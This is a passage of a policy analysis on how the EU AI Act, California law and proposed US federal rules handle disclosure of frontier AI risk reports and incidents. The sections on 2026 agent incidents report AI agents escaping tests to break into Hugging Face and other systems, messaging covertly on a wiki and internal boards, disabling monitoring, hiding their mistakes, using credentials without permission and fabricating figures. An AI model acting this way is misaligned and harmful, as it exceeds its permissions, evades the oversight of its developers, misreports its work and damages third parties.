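The European Union's regulator can inspect a developer's models, while California's officials receive summaries from developers but cannot inspect a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose and to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Most of the information goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises these models, and the public receives much less.

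### What the Act requires of every developer

The Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever their developers are based, and has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". The definition that accompanies artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* limits this to risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through possible harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. California's definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower.

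A developer of such a model must notify the Commission and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The legal text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya also requires the developer to mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, to protect the model and its hardware against attack, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that releasing the model under an open licence does not remove these duties. Serious incidents include serious harm to property, so a developer might have to report a costly break-in even if it injured nobody and fell outside California's law.

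These duties produce very little that the public can read. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists only one document that developers must publish, a summary of the content used to train the model. The summary mainly helps copyright owners. People worried about a pandemic have no equivalent right to see the results of a model's biology tests or its incident reports.

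### What a signatory promises

The Act describes these duties in a few lines, and the Code explains how to carry them out. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies and other groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last of these, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), concerns only the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

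A signatory first writes a safety framework for its models as a group, then a model report on each model, and sends both to the AI Office. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company's model reports record the results of its risk assessments and the safeguards it has adopted. OpenAI also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. A list of those changes would help outsiders watch for them, but OpenAI does not promise to publish it.

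OpenAI says it will update a model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after further training or a serious incident. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception avoids work on a report that will soon matter less, but customers may keep using the older model after its successor is released.

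The Act requires incidents to be reported without undue delay but sets no deadline in days. The Code sets deadlines based on severity, which makes it easier to show that a signatory was late. A developer that has not signed can argue about what counts as undue delay, much as a company can under the SEC's cyber rule.

The public sees only part of this material. OpenAI describes its 20-page Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of the framework it keeps under the Code. It also publishes details of its assessments in system cards. The same document is also its framework under California law, so both systems rely partly on risk tiers that OpenAI defined itself. The European system differs mainly in that the AI Office can then question the company's choices and examine the model.

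### Companies that did not sign

According to Arab 48, the code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. xAI's partial signature matters little for catastrophic risk, since it accepted the relevant chapter. Meta's refusal matters more, but the Act still applies to the company.

A developer that does not sign the Code must still meet every legal duty and show its compliance by another adequate method. It has more freedom over how to comply, but less certainty that the AI Office will accept its approach. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters another way. If he is right,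 the AI Office now uses the voluntary Code to assess all developers, including those that have not signed it.

The European Code is a stronger form of soft law than the White House or Seoul commitments because a company that withdraws from it must immediately find another way to comply with the Act. Companies that abandoned the White House or Seoul commitments might face criticism, but they had no underlying duty to meet.

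### Powers, fines and the first requests

The duties began on 2 August 2025, with extra time for developers of models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

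The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. (Mätzler gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.) One set went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A request does not imply that its recipient has broken the law, but it must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

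The Commission did not initially name the recipients. In October, press reports identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. According to Euronews, as cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. The American states could have received the same voluntary documents, but the European system also let dissatisfied officials demand better ones.

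On 6 November, the AI Office sent the two companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the Commission asked these questions because, despite the companies' incident reports, it still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

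Her account is good evidence that a legal duty to report does not by itself give a regulator complete information. It does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic concealed anything, since a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Better monitoring might therefore give the regulator more information than a shorter deadline would.

Virkkunen told the journalists that the first step is always a request for information and that formal investigations could follow, though some newspapers have called the Commission's inquiries an investigation. By late November, the Commission had not announced a fine.

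### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

The agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

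Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official offered a compromise. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing but will apply them if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face.

The Act gives the official's reading some support, because it requires developers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. A test is part of development, and the victim of a break-in suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. The lawyers can reply that the exemption is explicit, and that a model is not placed on the EU market by attacking a company there. They have a stronger case for a prototype that the developer never intends to sell, but only the courts can settle the question.

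Even the Commission's interpretation would leave a gap. If the rules begin to apply only when a model escapes, the AI Office has no clear right to ask beforehand whether the developer's test environment is secure. The Office did ask developers of advanced models about this in its first requests, but most of those companies already had other models on the market. European law may therefore be little better than California's at dealing with models that are never released.

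### Reasons to keep reports confidential

The strongest reason for confidentiality is that publishing some findings could cause the harm that the tests were supposed to prevent. A full account of a biology test might contain a model's correct answers to questions that a terrorist would ask. A report on safeguards might describe a way around them that the developer has not yet blocked.

A model report could also reveal trade secrets to rivals, such as how the developer trained the model, what it cost and when the next one is due. Secrecy about costs or methods can protect a developer's investment, but withholding safety test results often protects only its reputation. Belfield notes that developers also call their training data commercially sensitive, while critics suspect that some of them want to avoid copyright lawsuits. A regulator can examine such a claim without publishing the information,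 which is an advantage over letting each company decide what to withhold.

The third reason is candour. Confidential aviation reports show that people admit more when the admission will not be used against them. A developer that expects its report to appear in newspapers might describe every problem in the mildest accurate terms, and it might also fear its regulator's reaction. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen said warnings about human extinction could be partly marketing, and that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This advice is reasonable, but it gives companies a reason to avoid calling a system very dangerous.

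Confidentiality does not remove that incentive, because the AI Office, unlike NASA, can punish those who report to it. The argument that confidentiality encourages candour therefore supports a separate channel for reporting near misses more strongly than it supports keeping legally required reports secret.

### Reasons to publish more

If only the regulator can read a report, nobody else can catch what the regulator misses. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

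Pour Demain and two other groups sent an open letter to EU leaders in November. According to Uuk's summary, they complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to develop the ability to check claims about matters such as computing power and test results. The groups campaign for stricter enforcement, but Virkkunen's admission that the Commission did not have the full picture supports their point.

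Publication is a relatively easy way to get more scrutiny. Academics can notice that a test was too easy, and competitors can recognise an implausible claim. Journalists had already told the Commission about incidents it did not know about. The Commission has also appointed an outside scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, whose tasks, it says, include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. They can supply expertise that the Commission's staff lack, but the Commission recruits them and decides what they see.

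Expert scrutiny does not guarantee public trust. If the AI Office reads a confidential report, finds it convincing and takes no action, the public cannot tell whether it was convinced, never read the report, or did not want to offend a large company. The EU also wants more investment in AI, which gives people some reason to wonder how strict it will be. Citizens need enough information to judge whether the regulator is doing its job, but they do not need every detail of a dangerous experiment.

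If the AI Office kept a confidential archive with full descriptions of every developer's unfixed weaknesses, it would be an attractive target for spies. For the most dangerous material, it would be safer for officials to examine the original at the developer's premises than to keep a copy in Brussels.

### Different details for different audiences

Most of these arguments concern particular details, so they do not require a choice between publishing a whole report and withholding it. Kolt and Brass recommend differential disclosure, in which each audience receives the details it can use safely. The EU already does this to some extent. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers technical documents for regulators and separate information for downstream companies, which build products on a model.

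Belfield gives an example from security. A developer could tell the public whether it thinks its protection against theft and sabotage is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government exactly which measures it uses. The public could then hold the developer to a clear claim, and attackers would learn little.

A biology test needs more levels. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to know whether its model would help beginners with laboratory work relevant to a biological weapon. It recruits 30 volunteers and gives them a harmless task that requires similar skills. Fifteen can use the model with its safety filters switched off, while the other 15 have only the internet. Six people in the first group succeed, and three in the second. The developer also asks the model hazardous questions and has specialists mark the answers.

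The table shows one way to divide the resulting report.

| Audience | What it receives | What the developer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The purpose and size of the test, the success rates, the conclusion and the main doubts | The hazardous questions and answers |
| Companies building on the model | The public version, and the safeguards they must keep switched on | How the filters detect dangerous requests |
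| Vetted outside experts | The full method, the marking scheme and each volunteer's anonymised result | Ways around the filters that the developer has not fixed |
| The AI Office | The full analysis, including weaknesses in the safeguards, and access to the model if it asks | Copies of the most hazardous answers |
| A few biosecurity specialists working for the AI Office | The hazardous answers, which they read on the developer's premises | Nothing they need for their assessment |

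The public version matters because the developer could truthfully announce that it found "no statistically significant" help even if the model had doubled the success rate. With only 15 people in each group, the difference between six successes and three could easily be due to chance, and the test would usually miss a real effect of that size. Anyone who sees the numbers can work this out, and publishing them would not help a terrorist. Facts about a test's reliability are generally much safer to publish than the material it contained.

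Readers also need to know what the developer compared the model with, which takes one sentence to disclose. OpenAI places a model in its second tier for biological danger if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. In the hypothetical trial, the comparison group used today's internet, where people can find help from older AI models. That comparison could make the new model look less dangerous, even if AI as a whole had become much more helpful to a terrorist.

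The expert level would help with questions that the public version cannot settle, such as whether the harmless task was a fair substitute for the dangerous one and whether the volunteers had enough time to learn to use the model. Belfield suggests that developers announce before training which outsiders will test a model and how many weeks they will have. The public could then judge whether the testers had a realistic chance to find problems, even if their full findings remained confidential.

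The developer can also share some details more widely later. Once it has fixed a weakness in its filters, it may be able to publish a description that would have been dangerous earlier. The full hazardous answers might never become safe to publish.

Kolt and Brass suggest removing developers' names from some reports. This could work for a minor lapse that any company might make, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was responsible. Customers and investors also have a legitimate interest in knowing which company had a serious incident, so anonymity suits lessons about near misses better than reports of accidents that harmed someone.

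Differential disclosure can fail if the developer alone decides what each audience receives. The developer could move an embarrassing result to the confidential version by calling it dangerous, and readers of the public version would not know. The AI Office can see both versions, so it can prevent this by comparing them, challenging unjustified omissions and stating publicly that the summary is fair. Kolt and Brass suggest that regulator-approved auditors could help detect misreporting, which would be useful while the AI Office has so few safety staff.

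## The AI agent incidents of 2026: what was disclosed, when and why

Who gets to read incident reports matters only if developers notice incidents and report them. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) repeatedly got into systems they had no permission to use. OpenAI noticed its agents' most serious attack only after the victim had. It said nothing about a milder incident until outsiders told the public.

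### Who knew, and when

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. About 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day.

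In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki and used it as a message board. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that safety researchers and journalists revealed this in September, before OpenAI did. California also alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

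Several other cases appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five developers in November. It cites press reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that another got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

| Incident | Date of event | Developer knew | Public learned | Who spoke first |
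|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| German wiki posts (OpenAI) | Unclear | Before the public did | Early September | Researchers and journalists |
| Australian government health database, the Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | Unclear | By 23 September | Unclear |
| Three break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
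| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | Unclear | Unclear | By 12 October | Apparently officials |
| Georgia vote data (Anthropic) | Unclear | Unclear | By 25 October | Apparently the press |
| Incidents at Meta | Months before disclosure | Unclear | By mid-September | Meta |

The entry for Meta comes from *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express, which reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months after they happened. The advocacy groups are also suing Google, but the four incidents they list at the start of their complaint all involve OpenAI or Anthropic. They also say that developers were reportedly investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events. That number is hard to interpret because a bypassed paywall and a break-in lasting days could each count as one event.

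The main delay at Hugging Face was in detection, and better monitoring would have brought disclosure forward by a week. A legal deadline that started at discovery would have made very little difference, because OpenAI told the public within about a day of identifying its agents.

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, the company's researchers later revealed that agents had been exchanging messages on an internal board since 12 May. The board remained until early July, and the agents found another way to communicate three days after its removal. If staff removed it because they understood what the agents were doing, OpenAI had a warning before the attack, and regulators might have wanted to hear about it.

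The wiki case is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the posts and only had to publish what it knew. Outsiders could not have inferred anything from its silence, since they had no reason to think there was anything to report.

Anthropic's record is mixed. It was the first to tell the public about its three break-ins, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, but the tests involved went back to April, according to a July Anadolu Agency report. The public apparently learned of the Philadelphia and Georgia cases from people outside the company. The timing of Anthropic's announcement suggests that one company's bad news may lead others to check their own records or publish what they already have.

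### Why OpenAI had not reported the wiki posts

OpenAI explained that it had no system for deciding what to publish. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company said its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it could report several cases together, or had included them in the system card for a new model. After the wiki case became public, it promised a framework for reporting such incidents.

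Waiting makes some sense, because a single odd episode may be a fluke and researchers learn more from studying several cases together. But people outside the company, including whoever ran the site, had an interest in the wiki posts from the day they appeared. Holding an incident back for a system card also ties its publication to a product launch, when the developer has good news to publish alongside it.

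The explanation is also a little awkward because OpenAI already had a procedure for reporting safety incidents to outsiders. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes an incident response plan that covers triage, investigation and external reporting, with alerts from automated monitoring, employees and users. OpenAI could fairly reply that this plan is meant to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, and that the wiki posts fell outside those duties.

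### The voluntary framework of 16 September

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*.

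| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving third parties | No fixed date |

If OpenAI placed a case in one of these tracks on Monday 5 October and counted from that day, ignoring holidays, it would aim to publish a simple case by 13 October and one that needed a minor investigation by 21 October. California's 15-day deadline for a reportable incident discovered on the same Monday would be 20 October. OpenAI's targets are therefore about as fast as the state's, and its results are public, whereas California keeps its reports confidential.

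OpenAI's plan is weakest for the most serious cases. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, according to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. A case that harms another company needs more investigation, and publishing early might expose a security flaw the victim has not fixed. But outsiders have the strongest claim to prompt news about these cases, and OpenAI has set no deadline for them. It says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Promising to do so within, say, three days of telling the victim would solve much of the problem.

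*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes two useful safeguards in OpenAI's framework. The framework favours disclosure when the importance of a case is uncertain, and employees can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them. But both safeguards operate inside the company and, as Forlini points out, the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI remains free to conceal a case. If it did, nobody outside the company would know that a deadline had passed.

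OpenAI published its first six reports on the same day:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such notes.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes intended to conceal its mistakes or misbehaviour.
- A model used exposed credentials without permission while looking for earnings figures, failed to find the figures and made them up.
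- Models put files on public websites without asking the user, in one case to create a source to cite.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal software store to exchange messages.
- Agents working together shared a file on public websites, though their instructions allowed only local files.

None of these is close to the Hugging Face incident in severity, and some might never have become public otherwise. They are better evidence that OpenAI is willing to publish embarrassing details than that it does so quickly. The company described the reports as covering the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, about 11 months before publication. The agents shared their file in April, according to The Indian Express, so OpenAI published that report about five months after the incident. Later reports will show whether the targets make much difference.

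OpenAI warned that the six reports do not show how often its models misbehave. Readers cannot work out the rate because they do not see the cases the company chose not to publish or the total number of tasks its agents performed. If each quarter OpenAI published the number of cases on each track and the number it decided not to disclose, outsiders could at least see whether the framework was working.

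OpenAI said it was acting because the industry has no common rules on what to disclose. It told reporters it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and was working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Until common criteria exist, a company with stricter criteria will seem to have more incidents than one that looks less carefully. This gives each developer a reason to wait for the others, so OpenAI deserves some credit for going first.

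### Would the law have required a report?

The Hugging Face attack involved no known death or injury, and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion, so most of California's definition of a critical safety incident does not apply. The part about a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring might. It excludes tests designed to bring out such deception, but this was a test of hacking. A model escaping its developer's control and attacking another company also seems fairly good evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

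OpenAI therefore probably had to file a report. If it discovered the incident on 20 July, it had until 4 August to send one to the Office of Emergency Services. The main doubt is whether the agents' behavior counts as deception. Varghese reports that they tried to hide their actions, but OpenAI could argue that they were hiding from Hugging Face and not from OpenAI, or that they broke through its controls without deceiving anyone. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report. Even if it did, the public would have to wait for the state's first annual summary in 2027, which will not name companies.

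European law makes a report more likely, because its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. OpenAI called the attack its most severe case of this kind but said the agents had reached only limited private data. If the Commission is right that the AI Act applies once a model leaves a test and affects the EU market, OpenAI had to tell the AI Office without undue delay. Lawyers who think the testing exemption covers the attack would disagree. The Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August, and the public has no right to read incident reports sent to the Commission.

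The German wiki posts were probably not reportable in California or the EU. They injured nobody, and using a web page as a message board can break the rules of a test without deceiving the developer. California's reporting duty would also have applied only if the posts showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI would have been the first to judge. The wiki's location gives EU regulators a plausible link to the EU market, but unwanted messages on a page are hardly serious harm to property.

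OpenAI's silence about the wiki was therefore probably lawful, and a faster deadline or a larger fine would not have changed that. The Hugging Face attack also involved uncontrolled communication between agents, so the wiki posts were the kind of near miss a safety regulator would want to know about. To require disclosure of such incidents, the law would need to cover a model acting outside the limits its developer set, whether or not anyone was hurt. It would also need a threshold so that developers would not have to report trivial errors, such as an agent misplacing a file.

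### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

The first claim depends partly on OpenAI's public statements. The California Attorney General alleges that the company assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to hold the models. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also accuses it of breaking its internal policies.

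The state does not have to prove a false statement to win its nuisance claim. According to IBTimes UK, it argues that unsafe tests put so many outsiders at risk that the benefit to society does not justify them. The state would have to show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public at large, not just that it harmed one company. For this reason, it emphasizes other incidents in the complaint, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

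It is unclear whether SB 53 will play any part in the case. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, and its opening paragraphs do not name the Act. However, Bonta's allegation about internal policies resembles the Act's ban on misleading people about compliance with a published framework.

Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure comes from OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of agents, and IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent saving a file in the wrong place.

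In its defence, OpenAI cites its published reports, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

Most of this concerns what OpenAI did after the attack, while the complaint mainly concerns what the company said and did beforehand. OpenAI's objection that every major developer has the same problem is more relevant. If no developer could reliably contain such agents, it is harder to call OpenAI unusually careless, but any promise of strict control also looks less accurate. Kai Chen, who leads OpenAI's alignment research, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because models had improved faster than expected and the company had lacked sufficient security controls. A court could read that answer as supporting either side. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

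### When a safety promise becomes evidence

The case is an early test of whether general consumer law can be used to police what an AI developer says about catastrophic risk. The result will probably depend on the exact wording of the company's statements. A claim that staff monitor every test constantly is a statement of fact that can be checked against the company's logs. A statement that a company takes safety seriously is too vague to disprove. A description of how a test environment is meant to work falls between the two, because the design may have been sound even if the agents found a flaw in it.

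Liability for false statements also has a gap when the victim is a third party. Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack if OpenAI had said nothing about its safeguards. A penalty for misleading the public may make later statements more accurate, but it does not directly penalise the break-in. The nuisance claim does address the break-in, which may be why Bonta brought both claims.

Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is more conventional. Filed in June, it alleges that the company falsely assured ChatGPT users that the product was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General. Users chose the product and could have relied on those assurances, so it is easier to link the assurances to the harm. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the suit's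 ten counts and reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

California's fine of $2,500 per violation applies to each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would together owe $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted, for example, the people whom a statement misled. But the court orders that Bonta wants would probably matter more than the fines.

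A promise can also bind a company more directly if a government makes it part of an agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report, notes that when Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with the company that required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety of each model. To enforce such an agreement, a state has to show that the company broke it, but doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived. Other states have less legal leverage, because a demand alone cannot compel an answer. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a joint demand by 15 states.

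The suits also show how voluntary disclosures can hurt the company that makes them. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company were able to disable monitoring, and its later research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. The advocacy groups quote Anthropic's share prospectus, which warned investors about accidents too large for insurers to cover.

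Publishing less offers a developer limited protection, although a lawyer at one of OpenAI's rivals could reasonably conclude that it is safer. A nuisance claim does not depend on what the company has said, and Bonta treats OpenAI's refusal to give details of every incident as a further reason to sue. Silence can also make an earlier statement misleading. If OpenAI knew about the wiki posts while it was still assuring the public that it had strict control over its tests, the posts would be relevant to whether those assurances were honest, even though no law required the company to report them.

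## The proposed US federal law and the voluntary White House accord

Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to tell the public about catastrophic risks. By early December 2026, six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and a bill called the FRONTIER Act was pending in the House of Representatives. Under the accord, companies check themselves and report to their own boards. The bill would require publication, outside audits and incident reports, but in its original form it would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on these subjects.

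### The accord of 29 September

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which made commitments to the White House in 2023, did not sign.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four steps that each company accepts. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems "in unintended ways". An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will independently do the same. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

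None of these steps includes a promise to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the public will learn the findings only if the company releases them. The 2023 commitments did include public reports on new models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology, but it is hard to expect that of people who cannot read the audits.

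Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Each company can apparently choose its own auditor and decide how much the auditor examines.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord adds no legal duties and that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its promise to hire an auditor would not be breaking the law. If it falsely claimed to have hired one, a state could sue it for deception, but only if someone discovered that the claim was false.

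The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. But a law containing only these four steps would require audits while leaving the results private.

### Earlier attempts to override state laws

The administration and its allies in Congress tried to limit state AI laws before there were federal rules to replace them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

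Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Butler (2025) pointed out in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The task force instead has to persuade a court that a state's law is invalid. Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's challenge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

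Political pressure has been more effective. In February 2026, the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it did not pass the Senate.

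On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act as a compromise. It combined federal safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws that regulate how companies develop AI models. Two software and technology trade groups supported the draft, but the Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

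The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines three tiers of developers, and each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

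| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report by the day of release; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outsider audit compliance every year; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
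| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess its safeguards continuously and report at least every six months |

The bill addresses the complaint that California lets developers write the standard they must meet. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The licensed assessors would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the companies follow their own frameworks.

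The test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This could permit very dangerous models. On a simple reading, a model with expected benefits of $500 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would pass easily, because its expected harm would be only $100 billion. Yet most of that harm might fall on people other than the customers who received most of the benefits.

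Developers would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit or assessment within 30 days. If officials thought a company had removed too much from an assessment, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. The publication requirement is the clearest difference from the accord, which also provides for outside review but keeps the results inside the company.

Incident reports would remain confidential. Developers would send them to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could ask to receive them too. Congress would get only anonymised totals, in annual reports due from January 2028.

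The bill's duty to report is broader than California's, however. A developer would have to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. It would have 72 hours from when it knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, a clearer starting point than California's undefined "discovery". The bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI might have had to report many of the 80-odd cases it described to California's attorney general, including trivial ones.

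The fines would also be larger, up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that published its transparency report three weeks late could owe up to $21 million.

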